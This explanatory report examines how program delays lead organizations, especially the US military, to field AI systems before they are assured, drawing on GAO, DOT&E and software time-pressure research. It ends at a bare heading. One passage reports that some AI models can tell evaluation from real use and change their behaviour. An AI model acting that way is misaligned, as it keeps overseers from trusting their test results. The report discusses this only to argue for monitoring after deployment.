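# How Schedule Delays Lead Organizations to Field AI Systems Before They Are Assured

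## What counts as fielding an AI system before it is assured?

Fielding an AI system means giving it to its intended users for real use. Organizations normally do this after a series of checks that give confidence the system will work safely and as intended. These checks and the evidence from them are called assurance. When a planned system runs late, the people waiting for it sometimes start using an earlier or rougher version before all the checks are done.

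Suppose a military headquarters has ordered software that reads sensor reports and picks out the ones an analyst should look at first. The contractor is two years behind schedule. Meanwhile, a small team has built a trial version to demonstrate the idea, and a dozen analysts have tried it. It works, at least on the reports the team gave them. The analysts want to start using it on Monday, which is understandable because they now read every report by hand and miss things.

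In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, define assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life and within its defined scope. They consider a system assured only when its stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the argument and evidence behind it. Assurance therefore applies to a particular use, so the trial version may be good enough for sorting last month's reports but still unassured for live reports from a different sensor. Somebody also has to examine the evidence and accept the remaining risk, so good performance alone is not enough.

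Kapusta and colleagues set no pass mark and leave each developer to agree criteria with the stakeholders. It is therefore fair to say that a system was fielded before it was assured if the organization had not completed the checks that it had planned or that its rules require. Complete testing is not a useful standard because every system ever fielded would fail it.

### The usual order of checks

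The classic sequence of testing before fielding comes from aircraft. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force, describes two phases that traditionally did not overlap. Developmental test takes place during design, to find faults and show that the system meets its specification. Operational test then has typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, to show that it works for its mission. A system that fails operational test goes back to developmental test. A system that passes enters service, and the Air Force declares "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. Full capability may follow several years later.

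AI guidance adds steps before, between and after these phases. The list below combines the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, with the rules for civilian agencies. In practice, programs overlap and repeat these steps.

1. Requirements: the organization writes down what the system is for and where it will work, in terms that a test could confirm or refute, and so exposes vague aims before anyone builds on them.
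2. Data tests: testers compare the training data with the conditions of real use and look for missing cases, wrong labels and deliberate tampering.
3. Component tests: testers run the model by itself on data it has not seen, to find where its answers are wrong or swing on a trivial change of input.
4. Integration and whole-system tests: engineers connect the model to the other hardware and software, where faults appear that no part shows alone.
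5. Security assessment and authorization to operate: specialists look for ways to break into the system or mislead the model, and a named official then formally accepts the remaining security risk, which allows the system to run on a network.
6. Independent or operational test: people who did not build the system watch typical users work with it, and discover whether something that meets its specification nevertheless fails at the job.
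7. Limited pilot: a small group uses the system on real tasks for a set time, so that awkward workflows and rare cases come to light while few people depend on it.
8. User training: operators learn when to rely on the output and when to overrule it, and instructors find out which parts of it people misread.
9. Documentation: developers record the data, the intended use and the known limits, so that a later user can see when a new task lies outside what anyone tested.
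10. Monitoring: staff measure performance in service and notice when it declines.
11. Fallback: the organization keeps a way to switch the system off, or to return to an earlier version or to manual work, which limits the damage from whatever every other check missed.

Passing one check is not a substitute for passing another. People can easily mistake authorization to operate for assurance, because it ends in an official signature and the software then runs. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets AI rules for federal agencies, states in its April 2025 memorandum that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorizing an information system. In the headquarters example, the network's security official could properly approve the trial version without knowing whether it ranks reports correctly.

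Independence matters for a similar reason. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI, requires that the independent test data share no items with the development data and that developers not see it. A team that knows the test questions can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. The dozen analysts had only the team's own reports to go on, so their good results provide little evidence of whether this happened. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, evaluators outside the company do some of the independent testing. Their access window is the time they have with a model before its release.

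### Why AI needs testing that continues in service

The traditional sequence assumes that a system will behave under conditions between the tested ones much as it did in the tests, and that the system in service is the same one the testers saw. Machine learning, in which a model learns a procedure from examples, makes both assumptions less reliable.

Engineers test an aircraft at chosen speeds and altitudes and interpolate between them. They can use physics to predict where its behavior will change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. By contrast, the Department of Defense warns that small changes in a machine-learning model's input can cause sudden, large changes in its output, and that in most cases no theory predicts where. These points may be scattered through the range of ordinary use instead of lying at its edges. Standard statistical test designs therefore tend to make such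 systems look more predictable than they are. In its guidance, the department asks testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst cases by actively hunting for failures.

Behavior also depends on the setting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports an example from Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. DARPA then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard who could disable it. Many of the novel maneuvers that had excited the developers led test pilots to shut it off. Part of that failure was the pilots' reluctance to accept the machine, which no test of the model alone could have revealed. CNAS (2025), the think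 tank's report on military AI testing, concludes more generally that technical measures may not correlate with operational performance.

Updating an AI system can invalidate earlier test evidence. In the same Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, contrasted AI with older military software, which engineers upgraded in blocks every couple of years, leaving time for a full round of tests. AI updates may arrive in "hours and days, not months and years", and a model that nobody updates becomes outdated. A change of use can also invalidate earlier evidence. OMB counts as a "significant modification" any change to an AI application, or to its context, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. If the headquarters gave its trial version to a thousand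 analysts in another region, the old test results might no longer apply, even though the code was the same.

Kapusta and colleagues treat assurance as something an organization can lose after fielding a system. It holds only while the system stays within its scope, remains effective and carries acceptable risks. Staff must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. The Department of Defense likewise continues operational testing after systems enter service. Program managers must set criteria in advance for when new tests are due, and test organizations must support the ability to return to an earlier version.

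Testing in service also covers things that tests before release cannot reproduce. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, point out that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, while a model may give different outputs for the same input. They want monitoring after release to confirm that a system works reliably in real conditions, track drift and unforeseen outputs, and find unexpected consequences of using AI in a new context. Their list of what to monitor includes functionality, service continuity, security, human factors, legal compliance and large-scale effects on people. They add that some models can detect an evaluation, so they may behave differently in use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press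 release for a large expert review, states more firmly that some models can distinguish evaluation from use and alter their behavior accordingly.

Methods for assuring AI systems lag behind the need for them. After holding three workshops and reviewing 87 papers, Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, until test procedures for it mature.

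"We will test it in use" can therefore mean that an organization has a sound plan, with performance thresholds, staff, money and a working off switch, or that it has only a hope. A check is postponed if the organization had planned to run it before service and then moved it to afterwards, even if the new plan uses a different name for it, but not if the organization always meant to run it in service.

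### Prototype, pilot, interim tool, program of record

The terms "prototype", "pilot", "interim tool" and "program of record" describe a system's purpose and official standing more than its quality, and several can apply to the same software over time. Developers build a prototype to learn from or to demonstrate, and nobody has yet shown that it meets the standard for regular service. A pilot is a trial in real use, with limits on users, scope or time. An interim tool fills a need until the planned system arrives. A program of record is a US military acquisition with its own approved budget line, managers and formal obligations. The military also has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for rapid prototyping or fielding that should finish within five years.

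At the headquarters, the late system is the program of record. The trial version is a prototype while analysts run it on old reports. It becomes a pilot if the commander lets the dozen analysts use it on live reports for three months, and an interim tool once the headquarters relies on it while waiting for the late system. Lock-in occurs if the tool then proves too useful or too costly to remove, even though nobody finished the checks.

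Whether a system is labeled a pilot or a deployment can decide which checks apply. An OMB memorandum requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, monitoring and operator training for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the memorandum sets no numerical limits. The agency must still apply the required practices where practicable and, where possible, let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sorts civilian agencies' AI uses into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. Agencies must report whether testing and independent review took place only for fully deployed high-impact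 uses, so they don't have to report this for a tool that stays a pilot for years.

Military AI can reach users outside the usual acquisition process. The National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to integrate and test AI in its major programs. The few examples its committee knew of, such as Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply machine learning to surveillance imagery, were added to major systems already in service, outside the usual program-of-record process. This is evidence of how Maven was fielded, but it does not establish that anyone skipped a particular test.

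### The three facts that make a clear case

A case shows delay leading to early fielding when a planned capability was late, people used something less mature as a result, and someone omitted, shortened or postponed a check.

Lateness is the easiest to establish if one looks at the original dates. Schedule slippage means a delay in a program's planned dates, including internal milestones, which can slip by months while the published delivery date stays the same.

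Finding a missing check requires comparing the test plan with what testers did. Some omissions are documented as waivers, which are official decisions that a required check need not happen. OMB requires a civilian agency's chief AI officer to justify each waiver in writing and report it within 30 days. Shortcuts, meaning hidden cuts in quality made to meet a deadline, are not documented this way, so written records will tend to understate how much an organization left out.

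It is hard to show that a delay caused an organization to field a system before it was assured. If the contractor had delivered on time and the analysts had still preferred the trial version, delay would not explain their choice. The trial version's early arrival would be good news if it had gone through every planned check.

Pressures other than delay can also lead organizations to use a system that has no test report. Shanahan warned in the Air & Space Forces Magazine article that fear of losing a competition with China could push systems into the field before they work as intended, which could happen even if no program were late. A minister may have promised a launch date, or an office may hold money that expires at the end of the budget year. These pressures also combine with delay. When development overruns and the launch date cannot move, less time is left for testing. Whether delay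 is the cause in a given case depends on what people would have done had the planned system arrived on schedule. If the commander would have given analysts the trial version anyway because a rival force had just shown off something similar, the cause is rivalry rather than the contractor's two-year delay.

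## How late do large programs run, and is testing to blame?

A delay of two years, like the contractor's in the headquarters example, would be ordinary for a large US weapon program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has assessed the Pentagon's costliest weapon programs every year for more than two decades. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programs with planned spending of more than $2.4 trillion. Of these, 75 are major programs, 23 are in the middle tier of acquisition and six have not formally started. Most are ships, aircraft, missiles, vehicles or satellites. GAO reports on IT programs separately, so its figures are good evidence of how long the military waits for big weapons but weak evidence about AI software that an agency buys on its own.

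### How long, and how late

GAO expects major programs to take just over 12 years on average from their start to initial operating capability. The 43 programs that have already reached it took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, compared with an expected 149 months for 17 that have not. The 12-year average leaves out six programs that have yet to set a new date, mostly after extensive delays, and GAO thinks the average will rise.

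The average was 10 years for 82 programs in May 2019, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). In GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), which covered 106 programs, it was almost 12 years, after growing by 18 months in a single year. Part of the change comes from programs joining and leaving the list. Still, the average has risen since the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition rules in January 2020 to deliver weapons faster.

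A program that takes twelve years is late only if it was planned to take less, so measuring lateness means comparing an old schedule with a newer one. Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, did this for 67 programs in *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (December 2011). Thirty-seven of them had slipped by more than three years from their most recently published schedules, so the slip from the original plan could be longer. He picked these programs because they were in trouble, so the typical program presumably does better.

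### What a fixed end date does to testing

In 2025 GAO counted six programs that had officially delayed their initial capability by more than a year. In 2026 it counted only two, but eight more had postponed events that normally come before initial capability, such as the start or finish of initial operational testing, or the decision to begin full-rate production. The Navy's Columbia submarine program has officially delayed its initial capability by six months, but it estimates that the lead ship is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

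Suppose the headquarters' contractor had promised finished software on January 1, followed by eight months of tests and delivery on September 1. If the software arrives on May 1 and the delivery date does not change, eight months of testing have to fit into four. The manager can run fewer tests, run several at once, or give up the time reserved for repairs. Giving up repair time works only if the testers find nothing that needs repair, but it is tempting because it keeps every test in the plan.

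Some current programs are in roughly this position. The Air Force has cut the test program for a hypersonic cruise missile from seven flights to five, and officials told GAO that the schedule still has "effectively zero margin," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). One significant failure would probably stop the program from finishing all five flights within its five-year limit. The program considers at least the first three flights critical to the Air Force's decision on whether to start buying the missile in fiscal 2027. Officials working on the new presidential aircraft said their biggest remaining risk was the compressed time for testing.

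Programs under this pressure don't always skip tests. Many that now hold their dates fixed have moved them before, and GAO considers further delays likely. If the date moves again, testers may regain enough time to test the system before it is fielded. GAO's figures are therefore good evidence that late programs face pressure to shorten testing, but they don't establish how often managers do so.

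### Unready technology on the fast route

The middle tier's five-year deadline is realistic only if the technology mostly works at the start. The Pentagon rates technology on a readiness scale from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked on actual missions. GAO treats a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in an operational environment. For satellites it accepts level 6, because testing in space is hard.

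Of 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Some of these technologies were at technology readiness level 3 or 4, which means a proof of concept or a component that works in the laboratory. GAO also reports that seven of eight current middle-tier programs still have immature technology. There are 23 current programs in all, so the eight are apparently those of the 18 that have not yet left. Another 11 programs started without identifying their critical technologies, so nobody could have assessed whether those technologies were ready.

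GAO's 2025 assessment looked at seven former middle-tier programs that had started with immature technology. None was ready for production or fielding at the end. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter program started with its critical technologies at readiness level 7 or above and moved to full-rate production within five years. Pentagon policy does not clearly require programs to start with mature technology. In 2026 GAO recommended that it do so, and the department agreed.

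Compressing the tests can then delay a program further. The Defense Science Board, a panel of independent experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, describes in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) middle-tier programs that took large testing risks to save time, then lost that time when integration tests revealed problems. The board also reports that hypersonic weapons developers in a hurry replaced step-by-step tests of components with full-scale flights of the assembled weapon, and that most of those flights failed.

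### Did the test cause the delay, or the fault it revealed?

Program managers often name testing as a reason for being late, but they may mean either of two things. A test may start late because no ship, range or target is free, in which case dropping it would have delivered a working system sooner. Or the test may go ahead as planned and show that the system doesn't work, and engineers then need a year to repair it. If the managers had dropped that test, they would have sent users a broken system.

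Gilmore's office, DOT&E, tried to separate these events. His 67 programs had suffered significant delays, official cost breaches or both. He sorted the causes into five categories: manufacturing and development (including software), funding and scheduling, faults found in developmental testing, faults found in operational testing, and trouble running the test itself. A program could have several causes. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) repeated the exercise on a larger sample, with case studies of 115 of the 320 programs on the office's oversight list. Each had slipped by at least six months and had a full-rate production decision after 2000. The study left out a small number of classified cases.

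| | 2011 study | 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 67 | 115 |
| Testers found faults that added to the delay | 56 (84%) | 87 (76%) |
| Trouble running a test added to the delay | 8 (12%) | 26 (23%) |
| Trouble running a test was the only cause | 1 | 0 |

Other causes were common too. In the 2014 study, 72 programs had funding, scheduling or management problems, and 61 had trouble with manufacturing, software or integration.

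Of the 87 programs with faults, developmental testing alone revealed them in 38, operational testing alone in 17, and both in 32. Operational testers therefore found problems serious enough to contribute to the delay in 49 of the 115 delayed programs. Operational testing comes late, when a fixed end date leaves the least time. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft appendix to a later update, gives the example of the Army's Spider munition. Developmental testers had concentrated on the technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. In operational testing, soldiers could not operate it, and the full-rate production decision came seven years late.

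These counts record how many programs had each kind of trouble, but not how many months it added, so a short wait for a target counts as much as three years of repairs. Since the office studied only programs in trouble, we can't tell how many programs found similar faults and still finished on time. Its category for trouble running a test covers only missing resources, faulty instruments and botched execution, so the table doesn't include complaints that the approved test plan was too long.

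Sorting the causes of delay also takes judgment. In 2011 Gilmore blamed the test alone for only one program's delay. The program was an Army command system, and the unit that was to test it had been deployed. By 2014 the delay had another cause as well, and the 2018 appendix lists the program under manufacturing, software and integration.

DOT&E also has an interest in finding that testing does not waste time. Inside Defense reported in 2014 that the new analysis could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected contest over its independence.

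People with less to gain offer some support for the central claim, that faults delay many more programs than test logistics do. The Pentagon's acquisition office, which oversees the programs that complain about testing, commissioned its own study at the time of Gilmore's. The study team interviewed senior leaders in program management and testing, and found no significant evidence that testers typically add unplanned requirements, cost or time. GAO, which belongs to neither camp, calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" in its 2025 report on weapon testing. In its view, programs start with optimistic assumptions about how they will do in tests, and testing exposes those assumptions. I find no comparable count on the other side, and the claim seems sound.

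Even so, managers have understandable reasons to resent operational testing. Gilmore found that it added an average of 0.65% to total acquisition cost across 78 programs. But that cost can take up a large share of the budget in the year it is due, near the end of a program, when little money or time is left to fix anything.

### Where test procedures do slow programs

The complaint has some basis in fact. In the 2014 study, 16 of 43 delayed Navy programs had trouble running tests, often because the necessary ships or targets were unavailable. Realistic testing at sea requires real crews, targets that behave like enemy missiles, and ships that are also needed elsewhere. Two target failures also delayed the Army's THAAD missile defense system by preventing flight tests in 2008 and 2009, according to the 2018 appendix. The interceptor had earlier failed six flight tests in a row, each time in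 a different way, so both testing problems and faults in the system itself delayed the program.

The Defense Science Board blames the sequence of tests as well as the equipment. On major programs the contractor tests first, then the government's developmental testers, then the operational testers, and the results pass awkwardly from one group to the next. Combined tests could serve all three, but government teams are often not ready to take part, and ranges and operational units change their schedules without warning. Staff at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that in the past testers usually did not share findings until the final report was signed, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs.

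Changes to operational test plans can also delay a program. Such changes will delay initial capability for one version of the Navy's DDG 51 destroyer by roughly three years, according to Breaking Defense's report on GAO's assessment. The first 13 follow-on ships are 55 months behind because of shortages of workers and supplies and ongoing design changes.

A more awkward problem for DOT&E's count is that a system can meet its specification and still fall short in the operational test. The Defense Science Board points out that this test can come years after a program sets its requirements, by which time the threat has changed. DOT&E would presumably count the shortfall as a fault found in testing, though the engineers built what the Pentagon had ordered.

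Software requirements can go out of date much faster. Kessel Run, an Air Force team that writes software for air operations centers, told the board that operational testers often judge its work against requirements that no longer match what users want. The team delivers about once a week on average and routinely releases software before developmental and operational testers have formally finished. None of this software is safety-critical, and this account comes from the team itself. Kessel Run is still the closest of these cases to an AI tool that changes every few days.

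The board collected evidence at eleven meetings but does not report how many programs were affected or how many months were lost. Its findings show that test procedures sometimes cause delay, but they are too limited to refute the counts in the table.

Much of the delay begins long before testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a budget process that requires the Pentagon to commit money years ahead, before it understands what a program will take. Officials have reason to sign large development contracts quickly, because money they don't commit may go to another program. Early reviews then rely more on paperwork and promises than on a working product, so the program appears on schedule until someone tries the system.

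While a program runs late, its users keep working with the old system. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for its GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion in spending. It will upgrade the old system instead, and it cannot make full use of some of the most advanced capabilities of satellites already in orbit.

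## How does a late schedule lead people to skip checks?

When a late program keeps its delivery date, testing shrinks because it comes last, and nobody has to decide that it matters less.

### How an overrun in building becomes a cut in testing

A two-year program might allow 14 months to build the software, 4 to integrate it with other equipment and 6 to test it. Suppose building takes 25% longer than planned, which is 3.5 months. If integration still takes 4 months and the delivery date holds, 2.5 months remain for testing, 58% less than planned. A 43% overrun in building would leave no time for testing.

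When a test is cut short, testers can be less sure that the system rarely fails. Suppose they run 100 independent trials a month and never see a failure. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. After six months and 600 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about 0.5% of uses. If they stop after 250 trials, the bound is about 1.2%. The full test has a 5% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 200 uses, and the shorter test has a 29% chance of missing it.

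Repairs make the difference larger because the changed software needs fresh trials. If a failure appears after one month and engineers need another month to fix it, the original schedule leaves four months, enough for 400 trials and a bound of 0.75%. The shortened schedule leaves two weeks, enough for 50 trials and a bound of about 6%.

These figures are valid only if the trials resemble real use and their results are independent. Neither condition fits machine learning well, because the worst failures may cluster in situations that nobody tried. The real uncertainty is therefore larger on both schedules.

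Teams often run late because the software was harder to write than expected, and such software probably contains more faults. Delays may well leave the least time for testing the programs that need it most.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), a review of 102 papers, describes a product development project whose internal dates slipped while its final deadline stayed the same, and pressure on the team rose. The root cause was chronic understaffing, so a longer schedule alone might not have fixed the problem.

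### Why a developer might hide a delay

Shortcuts are harder to see than shortened testing, which anyone can spot by comparing the test plan with the calendar. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from an operations research society, describes developers who were running late with software for a new factory. They chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, and met their deadline. A few months later the software failed as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

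Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modeled this kind of choice in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). In his model two developers work for the same manager, who can't detect shortcuts. Each developer knows whether her own deadline is realistic but not whether her colleague's is. If it is realistic, she does good work on time. If it isn't, she can report that she will be late, or take a shortcut and appear to be on time. Four quantities determine what she does:

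- p is the chance that a deadline is unrealistic. It is the same for both developers, and their deadlines are independent.
- C is the career cost to a developer of being the only one who is late.
- Q1 is the cost to each developer if one of them takes a shortcut, because bad software harms the reputation of both.
- Q2 is the cost to each developer if both take shortcuts.

The model assumes that C is larger than Q2, and Q2 is larger than Q1. Its developers care about quality, but they care more about not being the only one who is late.

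Suppose a developer has an unrealistic deadline and a colleague who always reports honestly. If she also reports honestly, she loses C only when her colleague is on time, which has probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is C(1 − p). If she takes a shortcut, she loses Q1. Honest reporting is at least as good for her when C(1 − p) ≤ Q1, or p ≥ 1 − Q1/C. At or above that threshold, honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing her behavior alone. With C = 4 and Q1 = 2, the threshold is 0.5.

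Now suppose her colleague takes a shortcut whenever a deadline is unrealistic. The colleague always appears to be on time, so an honest report always costs C, plus Q1 if the colleague took a shortcut, for an expected total of C + pQ1. A shortcut costs pQ2 + (1 − p)Q1, which is always less than C because it is a weighted average of Q1 and Q2, both of which are less than C. It therefore remains an equilibrium for both developers to take shortcuts, whatever the value of p. The table shows the expected costs for a developer with an unrealistic deadline when C = 4, Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 3.

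| Colleague's habit | Her choice | Cost if p = 0.4 | Cost if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | Report | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Reports honestly | Shortcut | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Takes shortcuts | Report | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Takes shortcuts | Shortcut | 2.4 | 2.9 |

When 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer loses less by taking a shortcut, whatever her colleague does. Yet both would be better off if both were honest. Averaged over all their tasks, including those with realistic deadlines, each would lose 0.96 per task, compared with 1.44 if both took shortcuts. When 90% of deadlines are unrealistic, she loses much less by being honest, but only if she trusts her colleague to be honest too. Austin predicted that developers above the threshold would settle on honesty because it suits both of them better.

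This leads to his odd conclusion that a modest amount of slack, the extra time managers add to a schedule to relieve pressure, can make things worse. Suppose a team has p = 0.6 and everyone reports honestly. The manager adds a little slack, and p falls to 0.4. Lateness is now unusual enough to be embarrassing, so developers with unrealistic deadlines start to take shortcuts. Four tasks in ten now contain a shortcut, up from none. Further slack would reduce that number because fewer developers would face an unrealistic deadline, and shortcuts would disappear if every deadline were realistic.

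Austin advised managers to keep two sets of dates. According to INFORMS, managers should add time to the developers' estimates when planning the project and subtract time when setting deadlines, which they should present as goals that few people regularly meet. Developers who were often late would then face little stigma.

The model leaves out independent testers. A developer has less reason to take a shortcut if she expects testers to find it, and a program that shortens its tests weakens this deterrent when deadlines are hardest to meet. The same incentives could also affect two contractors who supply parts for the same system, because each would rather the other admit to a delay first.

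### What happened when students played the game

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests of Austin's prediction. The participants were students near the end of an undergraduate software course at a German university. The experiments used the costs in the table above, so honest reporting should have prevailed once p reached 0.5.

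The students played in pairs. In each round they received eight points, minus any penalties, and learned whether their partner had delivered high or low quality but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic. In Study 1, 48 students made abstract choices over 48 rounds, with a new partner halfway through. In Study 2, 124 students worked on small web-page programming tasks over 11 rounds. Each student experienced only one value of p. Students earned between about 11 and 21 euros, depending on their points.

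| Study | p | Shortcuts, as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 75% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 42% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 44% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 21% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 40% | 36% |

Students who faced unrealistic deadlines more often were more likely to be honest about each one, as Austin predicted. In the second half of Study 1, nearly all decisions at p = 0.9 were honest. But at 0.6 and 0.75, both above the theoretical threshold, students still took shortcuts on more than 40% of unrealistic deadlines. Basten and colleagues conclude that the real threshold is higher than the theoretical one. Caution may explain part of the gap, because an honest student whose partner takes shortcuts gets the worst outcome in the game.

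The paper also concludes that more pressure can improve quality, but its counts for Study 2 suggest the opposite. A manager needs to know how many shortcuts end up in the software, which depends on how often deadlines are unrealistic as well as on how people respond. In Study 2, shortcuts were most common at p = 0.9, appearing in 36% of all tasks, compared with 26% at p = 0.4. Students at p = 0.9 were less likely to take a shortcut when a deadline was unrealistic, but they faced twice as many unrealistic deadlines.

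The statistics are also weaker than they first appear. The main test for Study 1 treats 1,524 decisions as independent, although they came from 48 students reacting to their partners. In a comparison of pairs of students instead of single decisions, the trend toward honesty was significant in the second half of Study 1 but not in Study 2.

The students also played for a few euros, with no promotion or contract at risk. Real developers talk to each other, negotiate deadlines and work through the night to meet them, but the students could do none of these. The experiments give some support to Austin's account of why people hide delays, but they are poor grounds for setting deadlines that nobody can meet.

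### What time pressure does in working teams

The broader research on software teams supports the simpler claim that people under time pressure produce more per hour but do worse work. Kuutila and colleagues compared the experiments and company records that measured results directly. Seven papers found that efficiency improved, two found it improved up to a point and then declined, and two found it fell. Nine papers found lower quality and three found higher. The reviewers suspect that quality falls because people spend less time on the work.

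That count is a rough guide because the reviewers recorded the direction of each result even when it was not statistically significant. At least one of the nine declines could easily have been chance. Two of the three improvements were weaker still, and the third was a correlation that was not adjusted for other differences between projects.

The review lists more papers on quality assurance than on any other stage of development, with 17 on integration, testing and the repair of defects, compared with five on programming. Researchers may study testing so often because defects are easy to count there. Another reason, the reviewers suggest, is that testing comes just before the most important deadline. In one survey of 226 people, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to software reviews, making it the most commonly named obstacle.

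A manager with less time for testing can still get as much evidence by adding testers. In an experiment on manual testing, hurried testers each found fewer defects but found more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers together could find 71% more defects than unhurried testing would for the same total effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicates. A late program can do this only if it has spare testers and enough equipment for them, and many weapon programs are short of ships and targets.

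Auditors, who also check other people's work, show a similar pattern. A Swedish survey linked tight time budgets to lower audit quality, according to *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*, an earlier review by the same group (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017). Experienced auditors made fewer errors under pressure.

Deadlines affect projects differently. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) examined 371 releases from eight open-source projects with regular release dates, using a program that scans code for poor practices and estimates how long each would take to fix. In about half the projects, these problems built up faster as a release approached. In Home Assistant, which controls household devices, this happened before 56% of releases, and new reports of problems rose sharply just after 85% of them. In Jenkins,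 which releases every week, the most common pattern was no change.

Edbert and colleagues found no proof that deadlines caused the increases, and the code scans can't show whether anyone skipped a test. Still, the projects with little change suggest that a regular deadline can be fairly harmless, perhaps because a feature that isn't ready can wait for the next release. A headquarters that has waited two years for one large delivery doesn't have that option.

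### When AI tools write the code

AI coding tools can shorten the building stage, but that doesn't necessarily leave more time for checks. If building took 10 months instead of 14, the organization could give the other four to testers, or it could use them to build more software, which would give the people who check it more to do.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling its developers' output within a year. The company measured progress by accepted changes per developer and reached its goal in the tenth month. The total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

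Human review became less common and less thorough. The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company did not review any faster, but it mostly closed the gap with automated AI reviews, which covered 84% of changes by the end.

Quality didn't visibly collapse. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly, and He and colleagues found no rise in follow-up repairs to AI-written code. These measures don't capture security flaws, outages or code that is hard to maintain, so they rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The company was not late, but it had set itself a target that counted finished changes and not how carefully people checked them, and reviewers came under much the same pressure as they would on a late project.

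Some developers report pressure to rush code reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviews with 24. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often. Asked about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted, 47% said they did so more often than before, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders leave no time for review when they estimate how quickly AI can finish a job.

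Only about 9% of those invited took part in the survey, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more willing to respond. Developers also did not report a clear rise in changes that lacked evidence of adequate testing, or in changes that went in without a review they had wanted to give. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI to help with reviews had no less trouble keeping up, although most thought it made their reviews faster and better.

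The size of each change matters as well as the number of changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that people should not review more than 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours, so a reviewer with one afternoon will skim it.

Deadlines can encourage developers to accept large pieces of AI-written code. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four participants in a 28-hour programming contest. All four wanted to check what the AI wrote. One normally asked for pieces of code small enough to follow, but let the AI write larger ones during the contest and worried afterwards about being unable to explain them. Four people can't show how common this is, but this participant's account shows how a developer can skip a check without deciding to.

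### Pressures from above

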